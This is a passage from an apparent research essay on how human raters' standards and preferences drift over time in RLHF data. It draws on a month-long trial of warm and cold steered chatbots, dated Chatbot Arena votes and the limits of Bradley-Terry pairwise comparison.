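Most of the observed changes look like learning. The person who hadn't thought about hashtags had no earlier preference to change. The proper-noun example is closer to a shifted standard, because participants relaxed the rule to suit what the model usually produced. Exposure to a model can therefore make people more lenient, although writers who discuss rising expectations usually assume it makes people stricter.

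One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. If raters do this too, their labels will change more slowly than their views, and a check for drift will miss part of the change in their views.

Participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* could choose their own criteria, but hired raters have to follow the developer's. In RLHF, criteria drift may therefore matter most among the people who write the guidelines. When they notice new problems in the outputs, they revise the instructions, and the labels change because raters follow the new version. The paper suggests that criteria may never fully settle, since they depend on the outputs and every new model produces different outputs.

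### A month with one chatbot

The best study of what people like over a longer period is a randomized trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the same language model, whose internal activity they had altered to make some versions warm and others cold. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and impersonal. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

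After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19.

Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking (the pleasure people get from an experience) from wanting (the drive to seek it again). Wanting did not fade in the same way. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. After four weeks, users of the warm versions rated their desire for future AI companionship 5.8 points higher than users of the cold versions did, after adjusting for their initial answers. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation,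 warmth had no significant effect on this desire a month later. Among the four-week participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less.

Both groups' ratings may have drifted toward the middle because people came to treat the warmth or coldness of their own chatbot as normal. This could happen even if everyone would still prefer the warm version side by side. Outside events can't explain the convergence, because random assignment made the groups comparable and everyone lived through the same month. Asking both groups to choose between warm and cold replies at the start and end of the month would test whether their reference points had shifted while their preferences stayed the same.

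Kirk and colleagues found no such convergence in helpfulness ratings and take this as a sign that only the enjoyment wore off. But over the whole month the warm versions were rated only 0.2 points more helpful than the cold ones, so there was little difference that could have shrunk. Helpfulness ratings did change in one respect, falling by 0.28 points per session for people discussing emotional topics, relative to people discussing politics.

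Getting used to something would normally make people rate it lower, not want more of it, so a shifted reference point is a less natural explanation for the increased desire for companionship. The increase is therefore better evidence of a change in what people want. It comes from stated intentions at the end of the experiment, so it may not have lasted. It also concerns whether people want a companion, not which of two replies a rater would choose.

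If enjoyment of warmth does fade in side-by-side choices, labels would drift noticeably. For example, if a warm reply initially beats a cold one 60% of the time, and its reward advantage then shrinks in the same proportion as the engagement ratings, from 11 to 4, it would end up winning about 54% of the time. A reward model that always favored the warm reply would lose six percentage points of accuracy on those pairs.

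Raters may tire of particular phrases too. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that people and AI judges whose choices make up public preference datasets favor responses containing "rather than" and similar contrasts. Yet about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoyed the two researchers who labelled them, and almost none of the 2019 uses did. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that the phrase can help a single response, but that annoyance builds up over a whole text and so can't be measured by comparing two responses. The annoyance could also build up over the hundreds of responses that a rater reads, in which case experienced raters should like the phrase less than new ones do. Nobody seems to have checked this, although a developer who records which rater made each choice could easily do so.

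### Dated votes on the same models

Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, 2026) analyzed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models whose versions did not change, so changes in the models can't explain any shift over time in votes on the same pair.

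Voters increasingly called both answers bad, even when Chen compared votes by the same voter on the same pair of models. Voters who joined later were already harsher in their first recorded vote. But when voters did pick a winner, the stronger model's share of the votes stayed flat through 2024. By the end of the whole period, the average new model led the average 2023 model by about 220 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 78%. But the share of "both are bad" votes ended close to where it began, which suggests that voters' expectations rose about as fast as the models improved.

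The newcomers' harshness couldn't have come from voting on the site. They may have used better models elsewhere or heard more about what AI could do. An RLHF rater who uses a good chatbot at home could likewise bring higher expectations to work, so replacing experienced raters with new ones wouldn't necessarily restore the old standard.

Changes in what voters ask could produce a similar pattern. Suppose voters ask two models for birthday poems in 2023 and for working web applications in 2024. Both models may write decent poems and fail at the applications, so "both are bad" votes will rise even if nobody's standards have changed. Following the same voter doesn't rule this out, because people learn to make harder requests. Chen also found that a monthly adjustment estimated from votes on other models removed the drift from the votes on each model, which shows that the cause was common to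 all the models, as harder requests would be.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examined questions that people sent to OpenAI models through a free service between April 2023 and May 2024, which is most of the period Chen studied. The questions shifted from month to month and differed between early and late adopters. Models trained on one group's questions lost 88% of comparisons against models trained on questions from the group being tested.

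People who vote often may also be unusual. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the project's own paper, reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. An analysis that follows individual voters over time therefore has to rely on the much smaller number who kept coming back. The site also collects more votes on models of similar strength, which would distort trends in the overall totals but not in votes on a fixed pair of models.

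The steady share of wins is evidence against the idea in Anthropic's 2022 report that exposure to better models had compressed the differences between weaker ones. If that had happened on Chatbot Arena, the stronger model's share should have fallen toward 50%. However, a steady share doesn't prove that voters' tastes stayed the same. A model that is more accurate, clearer and better organized than another will keep winning even if voters start to care more about accuracy and less about organization.

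An anchor set of questions and answers from 2023, shown to today's voters, would keep the questions fixed as well as the models.

### Why comparisons drift less than ratings

Chen's results make sense if a voter's general standard affects whether an answer is acceptable but not which answer is better. When voters expect more, both answers are more likely to fall below their threshold, but the choice between them stays the same because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Higher standards therefore change scores, harm labels and "both are bad" votes, but have little effect on data that records only which answer is better.

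Comparisons become vulnerable again to shifts in raters' absolute standards if the guidelines include a threshold. Many guidelines amount to "choose the more helpful response, unless it is harmful". A rater might compare an explanation of how phishing emails fool people with a polite refusal. She chooses the explanation while she considers it acceptable. If the worst responses then become rare and her idea of harm widens to include the explanation, she chooses the refusal, even though she still finds the explanation more helpful and follows the same rule.

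A shift in raters' thresholds can also change which comparisons the developer keeps. Meta, for example, dropped safety comparisons in which the preferred response was unsafe. If raters became quicker to call responses unsafe, this rule would remove a different set of pairs, even if raters still preferred the same response in every pair.

The other items people have seen may also affect how different two items look. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that people's similarity judgments changed when 90% of the items came from one category, even though nobody had asked them to sort the items into categories. If the same is true of model responses, raters who have seen many good ones might perceive a smaller or larger gap between two old ones. In the Bradley-Terry formula, shrinking a gap from 1.0 to 0.7 lowers the better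 response's chance of winning from 73% to 67%. The rater would still usually choose the better response, but less often, and it would look to the developer as if the two responses had become closer in quality.

The formula also assumes that a response has the same reward regardless of which response it is compared with. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that this assumption fails on Chatbot Arena. When two versions of the same model compete, the better one wins more often than their results against shared opponents imply. The effect multiplied the log-odds by about 1.36 when each model had a separate score for each week to allow for drift in models and voters. At that size, a version expected to win 60% of the time would win about 63%. The formula closely fit results between unrelated models. A developer who switched from comparing different models to comparing versions of one model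 could therefore get clearer choices without any change in the raters.

*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) found that people's judgments of which treatment was more ethical could reverse when the task changed. Quantitative information seemed to stand out when people evaluated treatments together, and qualitative information when they evaluated them separately, rated them or chose between them. The findings that the category of unethical proposals widened and that warm chatbots became less appealing both come from judgments of one item at a time, so asking people to compare items might not show the same changes.

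Using comparisons also doesn't prevent drift caused by raters learning to spot flaws. A rater who discovers that a model often invents citations will start rejecting responses she used to choose, in side-by-side comparisons as much as in ratings. A developer could test for this by having experienced and new raters judge the same set of old response pairs, then pointing out the flaws to the new raters and asking them to judge again. If the new raters' choices move to match those of the experienced raters, the two groups differed in what they noticed. In OpenAI's summarization project, researchers agreed far more often after discussing the comparisons, which gives some reason to expect this result.
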